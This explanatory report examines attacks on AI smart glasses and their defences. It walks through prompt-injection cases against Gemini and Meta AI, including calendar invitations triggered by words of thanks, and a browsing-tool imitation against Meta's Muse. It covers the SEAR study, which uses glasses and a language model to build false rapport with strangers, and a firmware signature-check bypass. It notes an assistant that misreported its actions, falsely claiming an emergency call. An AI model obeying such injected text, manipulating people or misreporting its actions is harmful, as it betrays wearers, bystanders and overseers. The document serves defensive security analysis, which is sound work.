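| Text changed by a library inside the app | Yes | Yes, the model's code deleted virtual objects | LLMR, a research system for the HoloLens 2 |

Nobody seems to have published a demonstration in which a hostile message, sign or sound makes the assistant on glasses or a headset take an action in the wearer's accounts. The Live AI accident and the attack on LLMR come closest, but neither reached those accounts.

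Combining results from different products doesn't show that a sign can open a window, even though a sign has changed an answer on Meta's glasses and an invitation has opened a window through Gemini. Each product has its own model, tools and checks, so multiplying a rate from one by a rate from another would give a meaningless number.

### What assistants on glasses may do

The companies' documents show which actions such a chain could use. Meta's *How to call and message on AI glasses* explains how to make calls and send messages by voice through WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram or the phone itself. The glasses can also read incoming messages aloud.

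Wearers in the United States who use English can connect a Google or Outlook.com calendar, and Meta planned to start extending this to other countries in September. The assistant then answers questions about events, summarises a day and creates new events. It notifies wearers only about events they have accepted, but Meta doesn't say whether the assistant's answers also leave out unaccepted invitations. If they include them, an attack of this kind might work through a stranger's invitation that the wearer never accepted.

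Miggo's attack used the same two functions, reading the schedule and creating an event. Meta AI might not follow an instruction in an event's description, though, and nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Google's first glasses with Gemini, made with Samsung, have no screen and go on sale on 10 December 2026, according to Ticong in *Samsung and Google Open AI Glasses Preorders*. Google plans to let them send texts, summarise missed messages and order an Uber, among other things, according to Izadi (2026) in *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*. Android Authority describes a Google demonstration in which a user chopping vegetables created a calendar appointment and then a task by voice.

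| Action | Meta's AI glasses | Google's glasses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Read aloud and send | Summarise and send |
| Calls | Make and answer | Make and manage |
| Calendar | Read, summarise and create events | Create appointments |
| Payments | None in Meta's list of voice commands | Order a ride, or prepare a food order that the user confirms |

The payment row is the least certain because Meta presents its list of commands as examples, and a function it leaves out may still exist. The list includes scanning a QR code, which is another way for printed material to reach the assistant.

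Google's glasses are also designed to let Gemini act on what the wearer sees. Google told a reporter from MobileSyrup that a wearer could look at a list of football matches and have Gemini add them to the calendar. In this case, text in the scene supplies the details of a tool call, as the wearer intends. A defence has to let the list supply the match dates without letting it control which actions Gemini takes.

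Nassi and colleagues also warned about two kinds of attack that they hadn't tried. One would hide an instruction in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps, to target anyone who asks Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. The other would exploit assistants that summarise incoming messages automatically, so the user wouldn't need to ask anything. Google advertises restaurant searches and message summaries for its glasses, although Izadi doesn't describe the summaries as automatic.

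### Filtering what the model reads

Google checks material for hostile instructions before Gemini uses it. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may then warn the user, leave out the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the material. An attacker could exploit a refusal to cause a smaller problem. An obviously malicious invitation might stop Gemini from answering questions about the calendar until the user finds and deletes the invitation, which is awkward for a wearer who can't see the list of events.

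Nassi and colleagues recommend adding simple rules that don't depend on a language model, such as searching for the @ sign used to call a Gemini agent by name. An attacker can't override such a rule with a prompt, but the rule may miss an instruction written in ordinary words.

The wording alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is hostile, as Miggo's attack demonstrated. A filter would also need information about who wrote the text and whether the user asked for the action. Schneier (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that developers can't block prompt injection as a class as long as models can't separate commands from data. If he is right, filters can make attacks rarer, but the tools need their own protection.

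### Separating outside text from the choice of action

Gemini already kept its agents separate, but the attacks passed through their output, the only thing they shared. Stronger separation has to cover that output too. Nassi and colleagues propose three measures that protect against different attacks.

The first limits chains of tool calls by requiring the assistant to ask the user before it uses a second tool for the same request. Reading a calendar and creating an event take two tools, so this rule should have interrupted Miggo's attack. It works less well against an instruction that waits for the user to say "thank you", because the harmful call then comes in a new exchange and may be the only one in it.

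A second rule closes that gap. Once the assistant has read outside text, such as an email or an invitation, it can't start another agent or change its saved memory without the user's approval. This would have caught the delayed attacks on the windows and the boiler, provided the rule stayed in force for as long as the outside text remained in the conversation.

This rule would often interrupt people wearing glasses, because a camera picture also counts as outside material. Asking Gemini to add the football matches would trigger the rule, and so would asking the glasses to read a message and reply. If wearers have to approve nearly every useful action, they will probably start approving without listening.

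The third measure has the assistant work out what it would do with and without the outside data. If the actions differ, it checks with the user. This would flag Miggo's attack, because a question about Tuesday's meetings shouldn't create an event. The football list would again cause a false alarm, because without the picture there are no matches to add. Running every request twice also takes more computing, and a wearer waiting for spoken directions would notice any delay.

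A developer could avoid some of these alarms by setting the permitted actions from the user's words alone. Given "Add these matches to my calendar", the assistant could only create events, and the model that reads the picture could only fill in the teams, dates and times. An attacker could still supply a false date but couldn't make the assistant send a message. This approach suits clear commands better than requests such as "deal with this letter", where the right action depends on the letter's contents.

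### Restricting permissions

Restricting an assistant's tools limits what an attacker can make it do. If Gemini had been able to read the calendar but not change it, it couldn't have created Miggo's event, although a hostile invitation could still have made it say something false. Nassi and colleagues advise users to disconnect services they rarely need, but leave this out of their risk estimates because most users aren't security experts and a defence shouldn't depend on switching off the functions people bought.

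Permissions on glasses are also easy to overlook. Meta connects a calendar to the user's account rather than to a single device, so a calendar that someone linked on their phone becomes available to glasses they buy later.

Gemini starts the video stream on Google's glasses only when the user clearly asks for it. During a demonstration described in Tom's Guide's *I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash* (2026), the journalist had to tell Gemini explicitly to use the camera a couple of times. Google added this restriction for privacy, but it also gives malicious instructions on a sign fewer chances to reach the model. It doesn't protect against malicious messages and invitations, or limit what Gemini may do once the camera is on.

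### Confirming an action without a screen

On a phone, the assistant can show a message, its recipient and two buttons. Glasses without a screen have to do this through audio. Before sending a message, Meta's glasses name the recipient for the wearer to confirm, read the text back and wait for "Yes", "No" or "Cancel". Before a call, they only ask the wearer to confirm the person. Meta's instructions for creating calendar events don't mention a confirmation, though the assistant may still ask for one.

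Reading a message aloud for the user to confirm works when the message is short. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-word message takes six seconds to hear, but a 300-word summary of someone's meetings takes two minutes. The assistant would have to shorten the summary, perhaps to "Shall I add an event on Tuesday?" That question omits the text in the event's description and who could open the event, both of which made Miggo's event harmful. For the confirmation to be useful, the assistant has to say where the information is going, even if it can't repeat all of it.

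Ordinary program code should write the question that asks the user to approve an action, building it from the tool call itself and including the real recipient. In Miggo's attack, Gemini gave the user a harmless answer while it copied the meetings, and a model manipulated in the same way could describe an action just as misleadingly. Code should also write the report after the action. When the Dutch data protection authority tested AI glasses, one pair repeatedly claimed to have contacted the emergency services without making a call, according to *Autoritățile din Olanda recomandă evitarea ochelarilor inteligenți cu AI*.

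A spoken "yes" is unreliable because it can come from a loudspeaker, and also if the language model decides whether the user has agreed. The invitations in the 2025 study told Gemini to act when the user said everyday words of thanks or agreement. A similar instruction might make the model treat an unrelated "sure" as approval. Program code, rather than the model, should check for approval, and it should accept an answer only to the question it has just asked and only for a few seconds.

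Confirming with a tap on the frame avoids the loudspeaker problem, and wearers can already wake the assistant on Google's and Meta's glasses with a tap. But a tap only shows that someone touched the glasses. The wearer may not have heard the question over traffic or understood it.

The phone is probably a better place than the glasses to confirm payments and other serious actions. Popular Science's *Google's Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which the assistant prepared a coffee order on the phone and left the user a "confirmation tap". If that tap is on the phone's screen, the user can check the shop, the price and the address first, and a blind user can have the screen read out at their own speed. Using the phone gives up some of the convenience of glasses, so this step makes more sense for a payment or a message to a new contact than for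 switching on a lamp.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, and a way to reverse actions afterwards. The countdown is risky because the action goes ahead if the wearer does nothing, and the wearer may have taken the glasses off or may not hear the announcement. Reversal can switch a lamp back or restore a deleted appointment, but it can't help once an attacker has read a meeting summary.

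## Smart glasses and a language model used to deceive the person opposite

Asking wearers for confirmation protects them from actions they didn't want, but it doesn't protect the person opposite when the wearer is the attacker. The target may own no device and may not know that one is present.

Social engineering is manipulating people into unsafe acts, such as opening a malicious link or giving away a password. In *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, Bi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether their system, SEAR, could help someone do this in a face-to-face conversation. SEAR combines augmented reality glasses with a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text.

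### From a face to a suggested sentence

SEAR's glasses, a pair of RayNeo X2, capture the other person's face and gestures, the conversation and the objects nearby. They can tell the two voices apart because the wearer's voice also reaches the microphones through bone, which makes its low frequencies stronger. The glasses do some of the processing themselves and send the results to a server, because streaming raw video continuously would take too many resources.

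The server searches for the face in a database that the attacker has built from the target's public posts, pictures and videos. A language model turns the matching entry into a profile that ranks useful details, such as a hobby, above age or gender. An agent based on the same model then chooses a strategy and suggests what the wearer might say, first to open the conversation, then to find a common interest and finally to win trust. The agent adapts each suggestion to the target's last reply.

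In one published example, the attacker congratulates a man on his recent degree, mentions a video game he likes and claims to have graduated from the same department. The attacker also says that mutual friends mentioned his interest in games. The system supplies true details about the target and a false account of how the attacker learned them.

Preparing the profile took 43.3 seconds on average. Bi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide this delay by waiting about a minute between first seeing the target and walking over. Each later suggestion took 2.8 seconds on average and 10.6 at most, which the wearer could usually cover with a gesture or while the other person was talking. Only one participant noticed something unnatural that the researchers attributed to the delay.

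### Sixty people who had agreed to take part

An ethics board approved the study. The 60 participants, 32 women and 28 men aged 23 to 62, took turns as attacker and target. They gave explicit consent, according to an earlier version of the paper that Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. They also agreed to let the system collect information from their web pages and social media accounts, according to *SEAR* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which describes the data.

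The 2026 paper places the conversations in "different real-world scenarios" such as coffee shops and networking events. The two 2025 papers describe controlled environments that simulated such places. The 2025 description is probably more accurate, since all three papers report 180 conversations with 60 people.

That total also fits the 2025 design better. In that design, each participant took part in three settings: an ordinary conversation, one with glasses and a language model, and one with the full system. The 2026 paper adds a fourth setting, in which the glasses provided only cues about the surroundings, but the number of conversations stays at 180. Bi and colleagues don't explain how the fourth setting fits into that total.

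After the conversations, participants answered a questionnaire. The table shows how many gave one of the two most favourable answers about the person who had used SEAR.

| Question | Most favourable answer | Second most favourable | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would you open a photo link from this person? | 40.0% | 53.3% | 93% |
| Would you add them on a social app? | 43.3% | 50.0% | 93% |
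| Would you open a text message from them? | 45.0% | 46.7% | 92% |
| Would you answer a call from them? | 35.0% | 50.0% | 85% |
| How much did you trust them before the conversation? | 26.7% | 28.3% | 55% |
| How much do you trust them now? | 36.7% | 56.7% | 93% |

### Stated willingness and actual behaviour

Bi and colleagues divide the attack into two steps, a conversation that builds trust and a later message or call that exploits it. They studied only the conversation, and nobody in the study received a phishing link. The "93.3% phishing link clicks" in Yu and colleagues' abstract refers to people who said they would open a photo link.

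People often behave differently from what they say in a questionnaire, and these answers could overstate or understate how readily people would comply. Participants knew that their partner belonged to a university study, so opening a link from that person was probably safe. In real life, a link might arrive days later, when the target is busy and less careful than someone filling in a form. Some of the acts also carry little risk in themselves. Most people would answer a call from someone they had just enjoyed talking to, and the danger depends on what the caller then asks for.

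The participants took both roles, and the questionnaire asked whether augmented reality made them feel more relaxed and whether they would interact with SEAR again. They therefore knew about the system by the time they answered, whereas a real attacker would hide it from the victim.

Bi and colleagues write that 26.7% reported strong trust before the conversation and that 76.7% chose one of the top two ratings afterwards. These figures aren't comparable, because the first covers only the top rating. In their chart, the top two ratings together account for 55% before and 93% after, and the 76.7% doesn't appear. The average in the chart rises from about 3.3 to 4.3 on the five-point scale.

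That is still a large increase, but participants gave both ratings in a questionnaire after the conversation, so they rated their earlier trust from memory. After a pleasant talk, they may have remembered being more wary than they were. More than half also recalled trusting a supposed stranger before the conversation began, which is odd. They may have known one another, or trusted anyone taking part in the same study.

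### How much the model added

Participants answered the questions about links, calls and trust only for SEAR, not for an ordinary conversation, so it is unclear how much of the 93% is due to the system. If 90% would have opened a link from any friendly participant, for example, SEAR added almost nothing.

Bi and colleagues compared the settings only by asking participants to rate their experience of each from 1 to 5.

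| Setting | Average rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 3.03 | 1.30 |
| Glasses only | 3.33 | 1.26 |
| Glasses and language model | 4.13 | 0.72 |
| Full system with the agent | 4.73 | 0.51 |

The largest improvement, 0.80 points, came with the language model, and the agent added another 0.60. But the target's profile was introduced along with the model, so the improvement may come from that information rather than the model's skill with words. A setting in which the attacker read a page of notes about the target beforehand would have separated the two effects.

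The study also didn't compare its attackers, who were ordinary participants, with skilled speakers. An experienced fraudster might do as well without the system. If so, the system would matter mainly by making awkward or inexperienced attackers more convincing, which could increase their number. That danger is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

Bi and colleagues don't report varying the order of the settings. If SEAR always came last, participants might have rated it higher because they had become more comfortable with each other. A good experience is also weak evidence that a fraud would succeed, since people can enjoy a conversation and still refuse to hand over a password.

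### Strangers on the Boston subway

SEAR only had to recognise people whose details the researchers had already collected, and Bi and colleagues don't report how often it matched the right person. In 2024, two Harvard students showed that someone wearing smart glasses could also identify people they had never heard of.

Students identified strangers on the Boston subway by combining footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes, a face search engine, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Their system also used public records to display home addresses, a result that nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life* mentions. A video of the experiment spread widely.

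The demonstration and the SEAR study each cover some of what the other leaves out. The students approached strangers who hadn't signed up, but they didn't measure whether they could talk these people into a risky act. News reports of the demonstration give no success rate, and a video can leave out people the search failed to find. SEAR measured how people responded, but only with participants who had volunteered their data. Neither project tested a whole attack, from identifying a stranger by face to defrauding them.

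Some wearers already use such glasses to approach people under false pretences. Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* describes a woman who talked to a man in what looked like sunglasses and later found a video of herself online with nearly a million views. In October 2025, the University of San Francisco warned of a man wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses who was approaching women on and around campus. These cases involved covert filming, not fraud aided by a language model, but they show that people talk to a wearer without realising what the glasses are doing.

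### Meta's plans for face recognition

Meta responded to the students by pointing out that a small white light on the frame shows when the glasses are recording. That only partly answers the concern, because even a person who sees the light can't tell that the wearer is looking up their name.

In 2021, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook and deleted more than a billion faceprints (numerical descriptions of faces), according to nextpit. The company also left face recognition out of the first generation of its smart glasses, citing ethical concerns.

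By early 2025, Meta was again discussing glasses that identify people. MacRumors summarises a New York Times report on a planned feature called Name Tag, which would let the glasses' assistant identify people and provide information about them. An internal document from May 2025 proposed offering it first to visitors at a conference for blind people, who could benefit more than most from knowing who is in front of them. The document also described the political situation as favourable for a launch, because critical groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns." The conference launch never took place.

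In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that core parts of a face-recognition system had been in the Meta AI app since as early as January. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. The inactive code would have turned faces captured by the glasses into faceprints and compared them with others stored on the wearer's phone. WIRED found that Meta had removed the code in the next version of the app, one day after the report. In *VICTORY*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) attributed the removal to public protest.

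Meta removed the code but hasn't necessarily abandoned the plan. In September, parents in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta had used Facebook and Instagram photos to develop the feature. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026), Meta called the suit meritless and said it had shipped nothing to consumers and made no final decision. Meta has also denied building a central database of faces, but Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* notes WIRED's finding that the system was designed to fetch faceprints from Meta's servers. By early December 2026, Meta still hadn't launched the feature.

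The risk to the person opposite depends mainly on whom the glasses would recognise. Meta reportedly considered including people the wearer already knows on its platforms, and perhaps strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Recognising people the wearer knows would tell an attacker little, but recognising strangers with public accounts would identify people whose posts could supply material for a profile like SEAR's. Meta reportedly doesn't intend to let wearers look up everyone they meet, but that restriction wouldn't protect people with public accounts.

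### Noticing the glasses

People can't object to smart glasses they don't recognise. The glasses make it easier to record people without their knowledge (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have named gaps in bystander protection among the risks. The recording light doesn't always warn people, because on newer Meta models it stays off when the assistant uses the camera only to answer a question (Biometric Update, *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*).

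A phone could warn its owner of nearby smart glasses by listening for the radio signals that the glasses exchange with the wearer's phone. Such a detector would have to distinguish glasses from earbuds and headsets, and it could be wrong in a crowded café. Even a correct alarm would show only that somebody nearby has smart glasses, not whether the glasses are identifying anyone. Most of the people it detected would be doing nothing wrong.

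### Keeping faces from the model and limiting face search

Manufacturers can hide bystanders' faces before a picture reaches the model. Google says that its new glasses do this on the wearer's phone, and its rules for developers prohibit face recognition and the identification of bystanders. Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* points out that ordinary photos and videos keep the faces, and that the documentation describes no technical barrier to stop another company's app from analysing the picture once it has camera access. It is unclear how Google would enforce the rules on apps from outside its store. An attacker who writes an app for personal use would have little reason to follow them.

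Such promises also need checking. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*, Meta said it made faces unrecognisable before its glasses sent them to the company's servers, but the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond says its tests found that the faces sent were clearly recognisable. Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and a Dutch court is due to rule by 24 December 2026.

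Restricting face search services is another possible defense. The Harvard students depended on PimEyes to get from a face to a name, so their demonstration would have been harder if the service had refused such searches or left out people who asked for removal. Such restrictions protect people whom an attacker picks at random, but they help much less if the attacker has chosen the target in advance, because a small private database is then enough, as in SEAR. At a networking event, the attacker may not need face recognition, since many guests wear name tags.

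### Refusals and unlearning

A company that runs a language model can refuse requests to identify a face or write a manipulative script, and it can close the accounts of people who keep asking. But Bi and colleagues ran Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, on their own server, where no outside company could block an attacker's requests or close the attacker's account. A developer can train an open model to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads the model can try to remove that training.

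The requests are hard to judge because the harm lies in a purpose the attacker doesn't have to mention. Suggesting a topic to someone about to meet a fan of video games is ordinary social help, and Bi and colleagues cite SocialMind, a research system that assists wearers during live conversations. A model could more easily refuse to invent a shared past, since an honest user rarely needs that.

Several members of the SEAR team have since proposed a defence of their own. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UNSEEN*, combine limits on what the glasses may capture, changes to the model and checks on the agent's suggestions during the conversation. The changes to the model use unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In simplified form, the training looks for the changes that

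minimise H( h(x₁), γ · v ) + β · H( h(x₂), h₀(x₂) )

x₁ is material about a person who needs protection and x₂ is other material. h gives the numbers that the changed model computes internally from its input, h₀ gives those of the original model, and H measures the distance between two sets of numbers. The first term pushes the numbers for the protected person towards a random direction v, scaled by γ, so that they stop being useful. The second keeps everything else close to the original, and β sets the balance. To limit side effects, the method changes only the parts of the model that matter most for the protected material.

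In a study with 60 participants and 360 conversations, the UNSEEN defence reduced the effectiveness of the SEAR attack by at least 61% for photo links, social apps, text messages and calls. This is the most direct evidence for any defence against SEAR, though it comes from researchers who also helped build the attack.

The result applies only where somebody has installed the defence, and an attacker won't install it voluntarily. Yu and colleagues argue that the defence helps even if only one of the companies involved enforces its part, but they rate each part alone as only moderately or weakly resistant to evasion. They acknowledge that an attacker can get round the limits on capture by taking control of the glasses' software. Anyone who has already downloaded the original Gemma can keep using it. Unlearning requires examples of the people it is meant to protect, so somebody would have to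 collect material about them first. It also does not affect the attacker's own database.

### What the person opposite can do

Training is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on a company or on the attacker's equipment. Yu and colleagues think education is not enough by itself. The SEAR study had no group of trained targets, so it provides no evidence on how much a warning would help.

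The design of the attack suggests teaching people not to treat personal knowledge as proof of acquaintance. A stranger who mentions a degree, a sports prize or a favourite game may have read about it a minute earlier. Asking which friend told them is a reasonable reply and may expose a made-up story. Teaching people to look for pauses is unlikely to work, because only one participant noticed them.

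The target has another chance to avoid being deceived at the second step, because the link, call or request for money comes after the conversation, when the target can take time and check with someone else. The usual advice about phishing still applies, even when the target has met and liked the sender. A trainer could measure the effect by having a consenting group meet a SEAR user and later sending them harmless test links. This would also provide the data on actual behaviour that the original study lacks.

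## Running unapproved code on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

A wearer who wants to hide what the glasses are doing may also want to change their software, which Meta doesn't allow. *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses* (2026) describes how a vulnerability researcher named Paula, who publishes as pamoutaf, began work on a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in July 2026 and ran her own program on them. The glasses failed to check where a program came from, an ordinary software flaw with a well-known remedy, so she didn't have to deceive a language model.

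Paula had been looking for targets for Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for hacks of commercial devices. The glasses turned out not to be in that year's wearables category, so she reported her findings to Meta and accepted a reward after disputing the amount.

### An Android device that gets its apps from a phone

The glasses run Android. They have no screen, so the owner manages them through the Meta AI phone app, which connects to the glasses, copies pictures from them and passes on updates. Paula intercepted one of these updates and obtained a full copy of the firmware, the glasses' built-in software, without opening the frame.

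Third-party apps for Meta's glasses run on the phone and receive data from the glasses' sensors, according to Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps*. They use the Device Access Toolkit, which lets a phone app stream video, take photos and use the microphones and speakers (Meta, *Device Access Toolkit Integration*). In December 2025 the toolkit was still a preview, and only selected partners could publish apps for the general public (Meta, 2025).

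The toolkit needs a small helper app on the glasses. When a developer switches on developer mode, the Meta AI app downloads the helper and sends it to the glasses to install. The helper then starts whenever a developer's app on the phone requests a session with the glasses. This gave Paula a way to get a program from the phone onto the glasses.

### What a software signature proves

A software signature lets a device check who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. The maker keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key on the device. In simplified form, the maker computes

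s = Sign( private key, H(m) )

and the device later checks

Verify( public key, H(m), s ) = yes or no

Here m is the program, s is the signature that comes with it, and H is a hash function, which reduces the program to a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the program changes the fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches. Only someone with the private key can make a valid new one.

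A valid signature doesn't prove that Meta approved an app. Android requires every app to be signed, but authors can use their own keys, and such a signature shows only that nobody has altered the app since its author signed it. The glasses therefore have to check the signature against Meta's public key.

### A missing check, and a check that could be switched off

Up to and including firmware version 126, the glasses didn't verify that Meta had signed the helper. Paula changed how the Meta AI app behaved on the phone so that it sent a program she had signed herself instead of the helper, and the glasses installed it. The glasses had no screen to show whether the program was working, so she made it beep a different number of times at each stage.

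Her program opened a shell, which runs typed commands. She connected to it from the phone over the direct wireless link that the glasses normally use to transfer photos and videos.

After about five days, the shell stopped working. pamoutaf wondered whether Meta had noticed her, but a routine update could also explain the failure. Version 127 began rolling out to a different model, the Ray-Ban Display, in late July, according to Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026).

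Version 127 did check the helper's signature, but a settings file could turn the check off. In effect, the glasses followed this rule:

install if Verify( Meta's public key, H(m), s ) = yes, or if the check is off

The phone fetched the settings file from Meta's servers and passed it to the glasses. The glasses checked the file's format but not whether it had been changed along the way, as Arntz (2026) explains in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*. Paula changed one value in the file, and the glasses accepted her program again.

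Companies often control new features through settings files like this one so that they can withdraw a faulty change without issuing new firmware. But a file that can disable a security check needs as much protection as the check itself. Meta could have signed the settings file too, or built the check so that no setting could disable it.

### Who could have used the flaws

Both methods required control of the paired phone. Antipov (2026) notes in *Android с сюрпризом за 500 евро* that they were not a way to attack other people's glasses over the internet. Phones normally keep apps from interfering with one another, so a malicious app on the owner's phone would probably have had to take over much of the phone before it could use either method.

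The owner, or someone the owner trusts with the glasses, is therefore the most likely person to use the flaws. Paula borrowed hers from her brother-in-law, and a less honest borrower could try to return a pair with a hidden program on it. Paula doesn't report whether her program would have survived pairing the glasses with another phone. The program also started only when an app on the phone requested a session, so a borrower would probably have needed an app on the owner's phone too. According to LWN's *Development quote of the week*, the software developer Matthew Garrett found a comparable problem with his doorbell, where someone who had once had legitimate access could keep a way into the device after moving out.

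An earlier attack was closer to one a stranger might use. OffensiveCon's *DEFENSE THROUGH OFFENSE* (2024) describes a talk on a Bluetooth flaw in Meta's first generation of smart glasses that let researchers run code remotely. The speakers were Baz and Guzu, one of whom worked on product security at Meta, and the company strengthened its defences as a result. Paula's flaws were different from the ones people nearby could exploit, which the Dutch regulator examined in six AI camera glasses.

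### What the program could do

| Ability | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Run a program that Meta hadn't approved | Shown |
| Play sounds through the speakers | Shown, with beeps |
| Carry out commands from the paired phone | Shown, with the rights of an ordinary app |
| Take full control of the system | Not achieved, although Paula was looking for a way |
| Use the camera or microphones, or read stored recordings | Not shown |
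| Change a picture or sound before the model receives it | Inference |
| Replace the assistant's spoken answer | Inference |

Cybernews' *Watch Me* says that Malwarebytes, the security company that published Arntz's article, warned that whoever ran the code would have complete control of the device. Arntz's claim is narrower. He says that the person running the code would be the one who controls the phone, and that malicious software could send footage to an attacker if it could access the camera or the recordings.

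It is unclear whether Paula's program could access them. An Android app without administrator rights can normally read its own files and use whatever its permissions allow. The real helper has to supply phone apps with video and sound, so a replacement might have received the same permissions. But Android can also reserve sensitive permissions for apps with a particular signature, in which case the replacement would have received fewer. The program had network access, so it could probably have sent out any data it could read.

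The flaws seem to be fixed. Cybernews reports that the second one appears to be patched, and Hackaday's *Hacking Meta’s Smart Glasses* (2026) says that the method no longer works on newer firmware. Both statements may rest on Paula's own account, in which Antipov found no independent confirmation. Meta agreed to let her publish the findings but doesn't seem to have commented on them publicly.

### Before the model and after it

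Code on the glasses could interfere with the assistant at two points. It could change the picture or recording before the model receives it, so that the model gives a sensible answer about a false scene. It could also replace the model's answer before it reaches the speakers. Paula didn't attempt either, so any estimate of their difficulty is an inference.

The second looks easier. Her beeps show that an unapproved program could play sound, and a program that can play a beep can probably play a recorded sentence. To pass the sentence off as the assistant's, the program would also have to detect when the wearer had asked something, and silence the real answer or play over it. The hostile library in QuestCameraKit had access to this information because it ran inside the same app as the assistant. A separate app on the glasses might not.

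Changing the camera image would probably take more access than Paula had. Android doesn't normally let one app alter what another receives from the camera, so an attacker would need to control the operating system or exploit a flaw in Meta's camera software.

An attacker who controls the phone may also find the Meta AI app on it easier to attack than the glasses. Paula had to change the app's behaviour before she could put anything on the glasses. If the wearer's questions or the model's answers pass through the app, the same kind of change might let an attacker alter them. Code on the glasses would then be more useful for reaching the camera and microphones than for manipulating the assistant.

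Training the model to resist injection wouldn't help against either kind of interference, because the model can't detect whether the picture it receives is the one the camera took, or what the speakers play.

### Repairing a check and repairing a model

The definite fix for a missing signature check is to have the device verify mathematically that Meta signed a program before running it. This check works whatever the program contains, so rewriting the program repeatedly brings an attacker no closer to a valid signature.

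Nobody has an equivalent test for prompt injection, because a hostile instruction can look just like an ordinary request, as it did in Miggo's calendar attack. Meta has published a case of each kind for Muse, an AI agent it launched in September 2026. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* summarises them.

The $300,000 flaw was in a login check that trusted requests carrying a marker added by a local program. After a change to the system, requests from outside could carry the same marker. A researcher used this to reach access tokens and conversations on test machines. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped assuming that local requests were trustworthy. The glasses had a similar flaw, in that they trusted a settings file because it came from the paired phone.

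The other case was a prompt injection, for which Meta paid $90,000. A web page imitated the messages of Muse's browsing tool and caused the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. According to eWEEK, the disclosure includes no independent test of that claim and no false alarm rate.

Detecting all 100 variations is a good result, but some attacks could still succeed. Even if the variations were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 23 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50. A real attacker would also look for wordings unlike those Meta had tested.

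Meta's first patch for the glasses could be bypassed, and no patch protects a device that hasn't received it. Because updates reach the glasses through the phone, an owner who wants to keep an old flaw may be able to block the update.

If ordinary code enforces the confirmation steps suggested earlier against calendar attacks, the developer can patch any bypass, as with the signature check.

### The right to run one's own code

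Paula's report started an argument on the technology forum Hacker News about whether she had found a vulnerability. Cybernews quotes the top commenter, who lamented that getting a shell on a device you own now counts as a vulnerability. Others argued that owners should be free to install their own code or change the firmware, even if they lose the warranty or support.

The practical case for running unapproved code is stronger for glasses with an AI assistant than for most gadgets. An owner with access to the software could check what the glasses send to Meta, or replace an assistant that gives bad advice. Access also helps independent researchers, as Paula wrote that the shell made it much easier to look for further weaknesses. She has promised a second article. Meta's toolkit lets developers build phone apps that use the glasses' camera and microphones, but it doesn't let them inspect or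 change what runs on the glasses.

Opponents replied that the firmware is the main thing separating useful glasses from a spying device, and one compared the case for special rules with gun laws. Meta's software stops recording if the wearer covers the recording light, including after filming has begun, and disables the camera if someone has tampered with the light (CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*). Meta told CBS News that companies offering to modify the light had closed as a result. An owner with full control of the firmware could presumably remove this protection, though Paula didn't show that her limited access was enough. Even Meta's action against modified glasses drew a complaint about ownership, in the headline of PhoneArena's *Meta is threatening to kill your smart glasses*.

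iPhones have long raised a similar question. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions and lets owners install what they like, but it can also expose them to malicious code, as iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) points out. In October 2026 the security company Calif jailbroke a new iPhone through Signal and iMessage, two messaging services. A flaw that can arrive in a message could serve a spy as well as an owner, so Apple has good reason to fix it whatever it thinks of owners' rights.

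Manufacturers could separate the two issues by giving owners an official way to install their own software. Some Android phones allow this and erase the stored data first, which protects the owner if someone else tries to install software. On glasses, erasing the data wouldn't protect the people in front of the camera, who bear much of the risk and have no say in what the owner installs.

Locked firmware doesn't fully protect bystanders. For Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*, a reporter paid $16.99 for a dozen stickers that hid the recording light but let enough light reach the sensor that the glasses didn't detect the cover. Outdoors, the recording light was undetectable. If a manufacturer wired the light to the camera's power supply, owners could run their own code without being able to film with the light off, but a sticker would still hide it.

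## The Dutch regulator's tests of six AI camera glasses

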